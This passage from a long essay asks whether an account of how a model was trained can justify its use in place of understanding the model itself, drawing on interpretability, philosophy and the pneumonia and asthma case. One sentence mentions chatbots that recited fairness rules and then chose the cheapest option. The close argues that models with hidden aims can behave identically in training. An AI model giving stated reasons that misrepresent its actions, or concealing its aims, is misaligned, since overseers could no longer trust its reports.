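where *D* is the amount of data and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to smaller runs. If *b* were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the loss by about a fifth. Biderman and colleagues also point to a prediction about memorisation, which researchers made before they ran the experiment: a model should be more likely to memorise text that comes late in training. The first tests found no effect of order, but better methods confirmed it. Kuditipudi (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, compared the likelihoods that more than 40 fine-tuned models assigned to their base models' training examples with the order of those examples. In all but six cases, the match was so close that chance would produce it about once in a hundred million tries at most.

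There is less evidence from intervention. Biderman and colleagues describe one group that changed when a language model formed an internal representation of syntax, which confirmed that this representation causes a later jump in grammatical ability. Work on designing models through training has barely begun. For example, a developer may want an image generator to draw women in a given profession at the rate found in official employment statistics. Matching that rate in the training images does not achieve this, and no current training method does.

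*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* forecasts that a mathematical theory of training will emerge, which it calls "learning mechanics". One reason it gives for optimism is that researchers already know the architecture, data, objective and learning rule exactly and can record every weight at every step, so the obstacle, on this view, is complexity.

The paper's account of sharpness shows the kind of explanation its authors have in mind. Sharpness measures how steeply the loss curves in its most curved direction. In the simplest case, the loss is a bowl, ½*sw*², with sharpness *s* and a single weight *w*. Its slope is *sw*, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

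$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta s w_t = (1 - \eta s)\,w_t$$

If *s* is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom of the bowl by more than the last. When researchers train real networks on the whole dataset at each step, the sharpness typically rises and then stays close to 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. They can therefore use the learning rate they choose to predict the sharpness they will measure. They still have no quantitative explanation of the initial rise for realistic networks, and sharpness is not what a loan applicant would ask about. The authors expect the theory to describe averages and other coarse quantities, and they concede that it will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own.

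This research programme departs somewhat from Lillicrap and Kording's argument, which relies on a training recipe that is short apart from the data. A full record of a training run includes the weights at every step, so it is thousands of times larger than the finished network. Studying the run can therefore provide the compact explanation they want only if someone finds a theory that condenses this record.

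### Neurons left over from early training

The course of training sometimes explains a trait that puzzled people who examined only the finished model. Image classifiers contain neurons, even in their early layers, that respond mainly to a single class of object. Researchers found that they could switch these neurons off with little loss of accuracy, and sometimes with a gain, even though the neurons seem to do the recognising. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why training produces them.

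They trained ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet and measured each neuron's selectivity throughout. The index is

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max} + \epsilon}$$

where μ*max* is the neuron's average response to its favourite class, μ*−max* is its average response to all the others, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.9 for balloons and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. In the early and middle layers, selectivity shot up during the first pass through the images and fell sharply over the next few. In the last layers, which have to deliver the classification, it stayed high.

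The researchers then tested whether the early spike mattered. Switching off selective neurons in the early and middle layers generally did more damage in the first passes than later on, although switching off random neurons did even more. In a more telling test, they added a penalty on selectivity to the loss. A network penalized from the start ended up significantly less accurate, while one penalized only after five passes did about as well as an untouched network. They concluded that the selective neurons in a finished network are vestiges, useful early in training and mostly idle afterwards. They suspect that these neurons provide a crude shortcut while the network is still nearly linear, but they do not know how the shortcut helps later learning. The penalty may also have disrupted early training in other ways.

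Information that a mature model relies on can make its answers worse early in training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a test that depends on the starting year of an event. The researchers replaced a model's internal activity at the last digits of the year with activity from a prompt that differed only in the year. In mature models of three sizes, this lowered the score by about 0.7. After 1,000 training steps, the same replacement had raised the score by 0.08 and 0.10 in the two smaller models and by 0.32 in the largest.

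Both groups got their results by looking inside their networks at several points in training and altering what they found there, not by deriving them from the training recipe. The studies therefore strongly support Biderman and colleagues' claim that scientists should study how models develop, but they give much weaker support to the idea that a model can be explained without examining or altering its internals.

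### Explanation by origin and by mechanism

Biologists have long separated these two kinds of explanation. In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), Ernst Mayr distinguished proximate causes from ultimate ones. Scientific American's *The New Meanings of How and Why in Biology?* recounts his example of bird migration, in which the proximate causes include how a bird's brain orients and navigates, and the ultimate causes lie in how the species evolved to migrate. In 1963, the biologist Niko Tinbergen went further and asked four questions of any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what it is for, and how it evolved.

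The computation in a neural network's weights corresponds to mechanism in biology, the training run to individual development and the objective, roughly, to function. Evolution corresponds more loosely to the years developers have spent keeping the architectures that worked. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* nevertheless compares training to evolution, and suggests that a network's mechanisms may be best understood through the process that produced them.

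Biology therefore gives process explanations a respectable place in science, but it gives little support to the idea that they can replace model explanations. According to the summary by Laland, Sterelny and colleagues in *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, Mayr thought that proximate and ultimate causes answer different questions and are not alternatives. Someone has to identify a trait before anyone can explain its origin. Ranadive and colleagues, for example, could explain the selective neurons only because others had already found them. A part's origin also doesn't reveal what it does now, as the reversal in the year experiment shows.

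Laland and colleagues argue that Mayr's division may now be holding biology back. Networks don't fit the division perfectly either. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, so its mechanism at one stage helps determine the data for the next.

### Knowing what would change

The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation treats origin and mechanism alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* (2001) describes causes, on theories of this type, as "handles or devices for manipulating effects". Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, give the definition: *X* is a direct cause of *Y* if and only if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y*, or its probability, while everything else stays fixed. On this account, explaining an outcome means knowing what would have changed it.

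Choices about training can be causes in this sense. The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* was one, and Lindsay gives another from vision. Image networks tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. Training on images that kept the shapes but varied the textures reduced this tendency, so the training images are part of the explanation for it.

Millière and Buckner use the same account to argue that researchers should intervene on a language model's internal activity. They say that just looking at the model's objective, architecture or parameters will not reveal how it manages difficult tasks. Woodward's account allows both kinds of explanation, because researchers can intervene on either the training data or the internal activity. The two kinds support different predictions. An engineer might use the lender's training records to predict what would happen if the lender dropped all the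 2020 loans from the training data, but she could not use them to predict what would happen if she disabled one group of neurons.

Biderman and colleagues warn that developers could search through enough configurations to find one with the property they want and still have no idea why it works. If the lender tried 300 mixtures of old loans and the last one stopped the complaints, it would have a reliable recipe but no explanation. A follower of Woodward could reply that the lender has still discovered a cause, since changing the mixture changed the complaints. That is true, but the lender can answer only one question about what would change. It could not say how a 301st mixture would perform, or whether the successful one would work for mortgages. Tice and colleagues were in a similar position when bad examples left their model better behaved after post-training.

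By this standard, the best-known success in predicting training does not yet explain much. Developers use power laws to forecast the loss of expensive runs, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* states that nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. Researchers mostly get the exponent by fitting a curve to earlier runs. The result about sharpness is far less useful to developers but explains more, because the algebra shows why the limit is 2/η and how it changes with the learning rate.

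## The case that an account of how a model was made can justify its use

A lender has to justify using its network even if no one can explain the network scientifically. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that this justification requires a process explanation, an account of how the model was made. A model explanation can show which rules a model follows, but not why it follows them or why anyone should accept them.

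### Inscrutable and non-intuitive

Selbst and Barocas distinguish two faults that critics of machine learning tend to treat as one. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can work out in their head how it will respond to a given input. A model, even a one-line rule, is non-intuitive if people can see what it relies on but cannot sensibly explain why that should matter.

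The invented lender told the woman it refused that her card balance was too high and that she had been in her job for only four months. Anyone can guess why those facts might affect repayment. But suppose the lender had also bought social media data, and the hour at which she usually posts tipped the decision. If the lender told her this, the decision would no longer be inscrutable, but she still wouldn't know whether the reason was a good one. Late posting might be linked to missed payments in the old loans only by chance, it might be a stand-in for her ethnicity, or it might be a real sign of something that affects repayment, such as shift work.

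Selbst and Barocas think people usually fill this gap with intuition, often without noticing. Intuition sometimes works. Rich Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model to predict how pneumonia patients would fare, and found that it treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Medical experts could see the mistake. Asthma patients in the records had done well because they came to hospital early and got more intensive treatment. But Selbst and Barocas argue that if the model had relied on skin cancer instead, the experts would have had no obvious reason to accept or reject it. Much of the point of using machine learning is to find patterns that people would miss, and rejecting the model might have meant throwing away a real one.

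People can also be too quick to accept an explanation that fits their intuition. In another well-known case, an image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which seems to make sense because wolves live in snowy places. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas both remembered this finding but disagreed about which animal had been in the snow. They concluded that the story would have been just as convincing with the huskies in the snow.

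### Why these rules?

Selbst and Barocas propose instead to examine the choices people made. They want to know what values and constraints shaped the project, how these affected the model, and how the institution uses the model's outputs. For example, a lender might want to minimise defaults, maximise profit or reach people whom other lenders overlook. If it wants profit, it may train a network to predict profit per applicant instead of default.

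Some of the most important choices are made outside the network. The invented lender's limit of 8 percent is a policy, and another lender might send borderline cases to a loan officer. Selbst and Barocas point out that a predatory lender could use the same predictions of default to find people in underserved communities who would accept an excessive interest rate. A complete explanation of the model would be the same for the honest lender and the predatory one.

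They imagine a lawsuit to show what records can add. A lender uses social media data to predict default, and does so accurately, but journalists discover that the model disadvantages Black applicants. Some rejected applicants sue, and the lender has to show that its practice is necessary to its business. When a lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with creditworthiness, she can only say that there is a connection in the data. Some legal scholars think the lender should lose at that point.

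Selbst and Barocas would then let the engineer explain why her team used the data. Her records might show that the team tested the model with and without the data and found a smaller racial disparity with it, or that more intuitive features worked equally well but were too expensive to collect. Selbst and Barocas do not think either reason is automatically good enough, and they find cost harder to assess. But a court could at least weigh these reasons, while it would have no basis for a judgment if it had only intuition to rely on.

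They therefore want developers to document their decisions, including the options they rejected and why. Developers could publish this record as an impact statement or keep it private until a court or regulator needs it. European data protection law already requires something similar for high-risk uses. Computer scientists have designed standard forms for parts of such a record. A datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), answers set questions about why and how people assembled a dataset, what it contains and what uses it suits. A model card, from Margaret Mitchell and colleagues' *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), states a model's intended uses and gives its test results separately for different groups. Neither form focuses on rejected alternatives, which the engineer in the lawsuit would need.

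Selbst and Barocas call records of how a model was made a "necessary complement" to an explanation of the model, not a replacement for one. They expect that neither intuition nor documentation will account for some results. Their argument shows that a model explanation is not enough to justify a model's use, which is weaker than showing that the explanation is unnecessary.

### Design publicity

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) go further in *Transparency as design publicity*. They argue that the public can judge whether a model's decisions are justified even if no one understands the model's rules, provided the public knows four kinds of fact.

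| Kind of fact | What the public needs to know | What the invented lender might publish |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The goals and moral constraints, and the reasons for them | It wants to limit its losses without disadvantaging any ethnic group |
| Translation | How the developers turned these into quantities | Default means 90 days behind within two years; fairness means wrongly refusing the same share of good borrowers in every group |
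| Performance | How far the model meets these measures, and how the developers tested it | Error rates for each group, with a description of the test loans |
| Consistency | Proof that the same model decided every case | Evidence that nobody bypassed the network for a friend |

Loi and colleagues' main example is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The vendor trains the system to get as many decisions right as possible, which treats admitting a terrorist as no worse than turning away a fan. Suppose 50,000 people arrive and one is a terrorist. A system that stops nobody makes one mistake, so by the vendor's measure it is better than a system that catches the terrorist but also stops ten innocent fans. Few people would accept that measure if they knew about it, but they could not discover it from an explanation of why the system stopped a particular fan. Loi and colleagues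 expect outsiders to attack such choices. For instance, security experts might object to the weighting of errors, and campaigners to how the database of faces was compiled.

They criticize counterfactual explanations, the "if only" statements in which the lender told the woman what would have changed her result. A lender who gives such an explanation takes for granted that lenders may judge people by their card balances, and treats her as someone who only wants a better result next time. These explanations can also hide discrimination or wrongly suggest it. If a postcode stands in for race, the explanation will mention the postcode but not race. An explanation may also show that an applicant of another race would have got the loan, which looks damning even if the developers included race to make the predictions fairer.

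Whether a lender discriminates in this sense depends on a pattern across many decisions. The fairness measure in the table, for groups *A* and *B*, is

$$P(\text{refused} \mid \text{would repay},\, A) = P(\text{refused} \mid \text{would repay},\, B)$$

and no explanation of a single refusal could show whether it holds. The lender's own records could not settle it either, since they cover only the loans it granted. Design publicity would let critics see that gap in the evidence, but it would not fill it.

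### Giving reasons for a rule nobody can read

Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, examines what giving reasons does for the people who make the rules, while most writing on explanation is about the people a decision affects. When an American government agency proposes a regulation, it usually has to publish its reasoning and data, consider public comments and explain why it rejected alternatives. Writing out its reasoning can expose gaps in the agency's thinking, an effect Strandburg calls the "show your work" phenomenon. It also helps outsiders catch bias or carelessness and helps people with different expertise work together.

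She finds that much of this still works when the rule is an inscrutable model. The people responsible can explain which parts of a decision they automated, what outcome the model predicts, which facts it uses and how officials should combine its output with other information. They can also record where the data came from and how they tested the model. This information alone can reveal serious faults. For example, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may want to know the risk of a serious crime, while the data record arrests for any crime. Anyone who reads the definition of the outcome can see this mismatch without inspecting the model's weights.

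But nobody can read such a rule to find out where it will go wrong. People who read an ordinary regulation can think of unusual cases that it handles badly. Strandburg returns to the pneumonia project, where the doctors and data scientists could in principle have foreseen that the records would make asthma look safe, but noticed only when they read the simple model. A neural network trained on the same data had presumably picked up the same error, and perhaps others that nobody would find. The experts had the information they needed about the data and still missed the problem, which is strong evidence against relying on a process explanation alone. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would use only interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

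An inscrutable rule also creates a difficulty for officials who may depart from it. A court can enforce a fixed blood alcohol limit without knowing the basis for it, but a judge who may depart from a recommended sentence needs to know what the recommendation already takes into account. A loan officer who can overrule the lender's network would need to know the same about its scores. If an applicant had just moved from abroad, the officer would not know whether her score already allowed for that.

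### Trust without explanation

Some philosophers think people can be justified in trusting a system without any explanation of it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, start from process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Under this theory, someone who reads a good thermometer is justified in believing its reading even if she has no idea how it works. Durán and Formanek apply the theory to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. They give four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation (roughly, checks that the program does what its designers intended and that its results fit the world), robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

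*Beyond transparency* (2025) extends computational reliabilism to algorithms. On its definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, and the evidence of reliability lies outside the algorithm. This standard can be stricter than transparency. The paper argues that, for an algorithm that labels suspects as criminals, an appeal to transparency would justify believing the label, while computational reliabilism would reject the algorithm as unreliable.

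Two other philosophers have made related arguments. Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), observes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, because they had evidence that it did. He thinks they should likewise care more about whether a diagnostic system is accurate than whether anyone can explain it. Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), doubts that interpretability is a clear enough idea to demand. She adds that people mostly want it to achieve goals such as preventing discrimination, which they can also pursue in other ways.

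These arguments support process explanations less than one might expect. A lender could largely show that its network is reliable by pointing to years of correct predictions, without telling anyone how it trained the network. But reliability also depends on which cases one counts. A network could be right about 95 percent of all applicants and wrong about most people who have recently arrived in the country, and a newly arrived applicant belongs to both groups. A process explanation helps here, because if the lender discloses that it has rarely lent to new arrivals, an engineer knows to test the network on them.

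The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarises a paper that applies computational reliabilism to medicine. The paper argues that transparency alone is not a sufficient reason to trust an opaque algorithm, but also that doctors should not blindly follow a reliable system's recommendations. It adds that acting on an output may require stronger grounds than believing it. The lender might be justified in believing that the woman's risk is 11 percent and still owe her a further reason for the refusal.

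### The comparison with doctors

People who defend opaque models often compare them to human experts. Patients trust a doctor because of her training, her licence and her record. They do not ask for a scan of her brain, which would not explain her diagnosis. If training and a good record are enough for a doctor, it may seem unfair to hold a network to a higher standard.

An obvious reply is that a patient can ask a doctor for her reasons. Defenders of opaque models can answer that people are often wrong about why they reached a conclusion. Strandburg thinks this answer rests on a misunderstanding of why institutions demand reasons. They demand them because people make mistakes and nobody can see inside a decision-maker's head, and they do not expect an accurate report of anyone's thoughts. A doctor defending an operation must give grounds that a colleague can check against the patient's notes.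 The patient can also correct those grounds, for example by saying that she stopped taking a certain drug last year, and the doctor can then reconsider.

Developers can give reasons for a network's design, and a doctor can give reasons for accepting its output, but neither can say what led the network to its conclusion about a particular patient. A chatbot will give reasons when asked, but people should probably not rely on them much, since some models recited a charter of fairness rules and then chose the cheapest crew.

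The comparison also assumes that training is equally good evidence for doctors and for networks. Medical students have much in common before they start their training, so an examiner who tests some of a student's skills can reasonably infer others. A network that passes the same examination may fail in ways that no student would, and knowing that it trained on good medical records does not rule this out.

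### What clinicians asked for

*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of what professional users want to know. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, convened an expert group of healthcare professionals, regulators and data scientists. The paper names 18 members, six of whom co-wrote it. In four structured workshops, the group discussed three models that predicted heart attacks from synthetic patient records: a logistic regression, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and a neural network. The data scientists showed the others each model's performance and several kinds of explanation.

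The clinicians cared more about the data and clinical considerations that went into a system's development than about the model's logic. They wanted to be sure its assumptions fitted medical knowledge, and would have liked a short briefing before using it. They were also interested in overall performance and regulatory approval. The regulators were more interested in model explanations, and considered it crucial to know which factors most influenced a model's predictions in general.

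This evidence only partly supports process explanations. The clinicians also wanted to know which features a system relied on, and they found explanations of individual predictions helpful, although the charts confused some of them and took too long to read. Alattal and colleagues report these views as general lessons, without saying how many clinicians held each one.

In a pilot study, eight practising clinicians who were not in the group assessed ten synthetic patients. After each assessment, they saw the neural network's prediction, its confidence and an explanation. All eight said that the explanations made them more confident. In five of the six cases where they had disagreed with the network, they switched to its diagnosis, and their accuracy improved overall. But they also accepted a wrong diagnosis from it. Because they saw the prediction, confidence score and explanation together,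 the study cannot show which of the three changed their minds. It shows that information can reassure users without helping them to catch a mistake, and the same could be true of the briefing the clinicians asked for.

### Incomplete and self-serving records

The people who write a process explanation often want others to approve of the model, so they have a reason to leave things out. They may also misstate the model's purpose. Selbst and Barocas describe a Chicago police programme that predicted which 400 people were most likely to be involved in violent crime. The city sought funding for it by saying that those people would get more social services. That purpose would have justified using the predictions, but the police only put the people under surveillance.

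Strandburg adds that public bodies often buy models from companies whose confidentiality agreements limit what even the buyer can learn. Developers can also omit details innocently. In the shipping experiments, 164 of 8,192 training examples were enough to reverse a model's behaviour, and a busy developer might easily not mention them.

Loi and colleagues reply that they expect only claims specific enough for others to challenge, not perfect justifications. Selbst and Barocas note that in a lawsuit the other side can demand documents and question the engineers. Strandburg thinks that even insincere reasons do some good, because someone who expects to defend a rule in public will try to choose one she can defend.

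These replies are reasonable, but they depend on outsiders with the time and skill to examine the records. Strandburg concedes that many advocacy groups may currently lack the technical knowledge, though she expects the larger ones to acquire it. The replies also work best against developers who conceal what they know. Cross-examining the pneumonia team would not have uncovered the asthma problem before the team noticed it.

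### When a sound process wrongs someone

Suppose the lender publishes everything and its network meets every target, but the woman it refused would have repaid the loan. Loi and colleagues accept that such mistakes will happen, because the information needed for perfect predictions does not exist, and some information that would improve predictions is too expensive or too private to collect.

Loi and colleagues nevertheless argue that the refusal is justified, based on John Rawls's account of procedural justice. For Rawls, people's shares of goods are just if they result from just institutions, and whether institutions are just depends on their general tendencies. Loi and colleagues treat the model as an institution. If its design is justified and the lender applies it consistently, then every decision that follows is justified, including the mistaken ones. They also reject making an exception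 for the woman. If everyone who wanted an exception got one, the model would no longer achieve the goals that justify it. If only she got one, the lender would be like a hospital that allocates scarce treatment by lottery but skips the lottery for the head physician's son.

Rawls's work also suggests an objection. In *A Theory of Justice* he contrasted fair gambling with a criminal trial. Any result of a fair bet is fair, because there is no other standard for what the result should be. The correct verdict in a trial depends on whether the defendant is guilty, so a court can follow every rule and still commit an injustice by convicting an innocent person. The refused borrower seems more like the defendant, since whether she would repay does not depend on the lender's procedure.

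Loi and colleagues could answer that repayment depends partly on choices she has not yet made, so there was no settled fact for the lender to get wrong. They say something similar about prisoners on parole. But that answer does not apply to a mistake in her file. If she has been in her job for four years and the file says four months, the lender has consistently applied a fair model to false information. To correct the mistake, she has to know that the length of her employment counted against her, and she could not learn that from any of the four kinds of fact in design publicity. Loi and colleagues do not claim that she could. They offer design publicity as a way for the public to judge a system, and accept that explanations of single decisions can still be useful to the people affected.

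## The case that the model itself must be understood

Developers who honestly describe how they made a network can report only what they know. If the network has learned something dangerous that none of them suspected, their account will omit it, and their tests may miss it too. The best-known example is a large American project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die.

### The asthma rule

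Caruana, Lou and colleagues tell the story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The project wanted to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks gave the best predictions. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted facts about the patient. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.)

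The researchers also tried a method that was less accurate than the network but produced readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that when asked about this, the doctors said they considered asthma a serious risk factor but the pattern was probably real. Hospitals had admitted most of these patients immediately, often to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Using this pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that had lowered their death rate.

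The team concluded that the network must have learned the same pattern, although the paper does not mention testing this directly. They knew they could fix the problem by leaving asthma patients out of the data, deleting the asthma column or relabelling every asthma patient as having died. They abandoned the network anyway, because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For instance, pregnant women might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma rule too, but they could correct that by changing a single weight.

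Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, which had 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients. They used an additive model with extra terms for ten pairs of facts:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j,k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here *p* is the probability of death, and each term raises or lowers a patient's score. An average score is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 percent risk. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise that score to −1.2 or higher and the risk to at least 23 percent. Doctors can view each term for a single fact as a graph and each term for a pair of facts as a heat map. The model's AUC was 0.858, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest and about as good as the old network's.

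The new model had also learned the asthma rule. It treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk, which had gone unnoticed in the original project. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care. The heart rate graph also showed that nobody in the data had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because hospital staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

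### What a data audit would have needed

Defenders of process explanations can reply that the fault was in the data, and that a better audit would have found it. Caruana agrees that the data was at fault, and the reply is partly right about audits. The data recorded who died after treatment, while the project needed to know who would be in danger without a hospital bed. Anyone could have noticed that mismatch by comparing the label with the project's purpose. An auditor could also have compared death rates for patients with and without each condition, and a low rate for asthma would probably have stood out.

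Without such a clue, someone trying to predict the problem would have had to know that hospitals treated asthma patients more aggressively and that this more than offset their added risk. They would also have had to realise that using the new system might take that treatment away. As Strandburg noted, the experts could have worked this out but did not until they read the rule.

Even if the team had noticed the mismatch between label and purpose, they would not have known which patients it endangered, because treatment could have distorted any of the 46 columns. Checking every pair of columns would have required 1,035 comparisons. Caruana and colleagues also modelled hospital readmissions with 3,956 facts per patient, which makes about 7.8 million pairs. In slides for another talk, Caruana (2017) concludes that it is "much too difficult to fully understand the data". He adds that collecting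 the right data on asthma would be unethical, since researchers would have to withhold care.

Deleting suspect columns is also an unreliable fix. The 2015 paper lists it as an option, but by 2017 Caruana was saying it does not solve the problem, presumably because other columns, such as wheezing, carry some of the same information. He also points out that an insurer forecasting its costs should keep the asthma rule, because it is accurate for patients who get the usual care. An audit can therefore approve data only for a particular use.

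A better version of the reply is that the team could have used a readable model to audit the data and then deployed the network, since the rule that worried them came from a different model. Caruana answers that the rule-learning method missed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which he believes the network had learned. A readable model can expose only the patterns it has learned, and a network may be more accurate because it learns more of them.

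Readable models also have limits. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, and the paper discusses only the six that added most to the risk for each of three patients. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at ages 67 and 86. The researchers suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and changes in insurance, and that the second may reflect doctors treating people over 85 differently, though they cannot rule out that the second is an artefact. Reading the model raised these questions, but answering them requires knowing how the data came about, which is part of a process explanation.

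### Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) argues in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* that institutions should use interpretable models instead of adding post hoc explanations to opaque ones, as many prefer to do. If a simplified explanation matched the original model perfectly, she reasons, nobody would need the original, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and a refused applicant cannot tell whether hers is one of them.

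An explanation can match all of a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model works. Suppose a model uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race, so an explanation that cites race might reproduce the predictions well, and a judge who read it would wrongly conclude that the model used race.

Explanations that assign one weight to each fact also cannot always express how much a fact matters, because its effect on a decision can depend on how much it changes. Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate this with insects. Someone who hears that a creature has six legs and four wings may decide that it is a bee. Learning that it has three wings will probably not change her mind, since a bee can lose one, but two wings would suggest a fly.

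Rudin's main example compares COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of another arrest, with a simpler alternative produced by machine learning. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors. The alternative has three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. The two had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. A defendant could check the three rules against his own record, whereas typing errors in COMPAS forms have sometimes affected bail decisions.

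This comparison is weaker evidence against neural networks than it first appears, because COMPAS is not a machine learning model. Experts designed it, and Rudin says its documentation indicates that people could interpret the model if the company published it. It is therefore a black box because it is secret rather than complex. Rudin also cites more relevant studies, in which standard and interpretable machine learning methods predicted rearrest about equally well.

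Rudin's criticism of post hoc explanations does not apply directly to process explanations, which do not claim to reproduce a model's outputs, but her recommendation to use interpretable models does affect them. If the hypothetical lender could get equally good predictions from an interpretable model, it would gain nothing by using a network and offering the network's training record as the explanation. Defenders of process explanations therefore have to show that no interpretable alternative exists, or that using one would sacrifice too much accuracy.

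### How much accuracy an interpretable model costs

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about tables whose columns have clear meanings, such as a lender's records. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different methods performed within 1 percent of each other on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again, and its most accurate models were simple ones. But the opposite view is still common. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, states that more interpretable models are generally less accurate.

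Recent comparisons give mixed support to Rudin. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) focused on additive models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes that study as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off, though restricted in scope. Its own benchmark compared 16 interpretable methods only with each other, on 216 datasets, so it does not measure the gap between them and opaque models. A modern additive model called an explainable boosting machine was among the most reliable methods for predicting a number. Choosing a method was harder for sorting cases into two classes, such as default or no default, because none was consistently best and the researchers could not predict from a dataset's characteristics which would perform best.

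The evidence least favourable to Rudin comes from TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 tables. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its leaderboard, which uses Elo ratings, as in chess, to reflect how often one method beats another. The last column gives the average share of a method's error that switching to the best method for each table would remove.

| Method | Can a person read the model? | Elo rating | Avoidable error |
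|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Yes | 988 | 34% |
| EBM | Yes, as graphs | 1,254 | 21% |
| CatBoost (many decision trees combined) | No | 1,400 | 17% |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | No | 1,957 | 4% |

On the usual Elo scale, CatBoost would beat the EBM on about 70 percent of tables, and Kumo-Tabular on about 98 percent. The EBM still rates higher than random forests, at 1,173, so Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against that older black box, but the newest models have pulled ahead. When *TabArena* (2025) first reported its results, the best method led the best linear model by 650 points. The lead is now 969, though the comparison is rough because the field of competitors has changed.

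The new leaders are tabular foundation models. Developers train such a model once on a huge number of tables. A user then supplies her own labelled records and the new case, and the model makes a prediction without changing its weights. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports that researchers still understand very little about how these models reach their predictions. The models also make a process explanation less informative. Cheng and colleagues trained theirs entirely on computer-generated tables, so a lender that used it could describe the training completely without mentioning any loans. The lender would have to explain its choice of labelled records instead.

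The lender can't be sure how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model, because it has 400,000 loans and only two of the 51 tables have more than 100,000 rows. The loss also depends on how the facts combine. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds additive models competitive on tables, particularly small ones, but not where outcomes depend on many facts acting together. Some researchers are trying to close the gap with networks that people can interpret. *XNNTab* (2025) describes one that, according to its developers, matched opaque models on two datasets and beat other interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested.

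Rudin could answer that a benchmark with fixed datasets leaves out the main advantage of a readable model, that people can use it to find and fix faults in the data. The pneumonia and electrical grid projects support her. In the pneumonia project, a few more points of accuracy on a test set would have meant little if the test set also made asthma look safe. Yet neither project shows that this advantage would outweigh a gap as large as the one in the table.

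For images, the dispute is partly about what counts as interpretable. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, claims that many techniques make image networks substantially more interpretable without losing accuracy, even on the hardest benchmarks. But in 2018 she acknowledged that interpretability is much harder to define for images, and claimed only that developers could build in "some forms" of it. A network that compares parts of a picture with stored examples is easier to follow than an ordinary one, but much harder to follow than a list of three rules.

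For language, the defenders' reply is much stronger. No known model that a person can directly follow performs nearly as well as a large chatbot. Rudin concedes that some high-stakes uses might require a complete black box, though she had not come across such a use. An institution that needs to summarise thousands of medical notes, for example, may have to choose between an opaque model and no model. Her argument could still justify choosing no model, but the institution would then lose any benefit the chatbot could provide.

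### Aims that look the same in training

Safety researchers are most concerned with exactly these large models, for which nobody has an interpretable alternative. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training changes a model's weights according to how the model behaves on the cases that training covers.
2. Models with different internal aims can behave identically on those cases.
3. The same models may behave differently on other cases.
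4. So a record of training cannot show which aim a model has learned.

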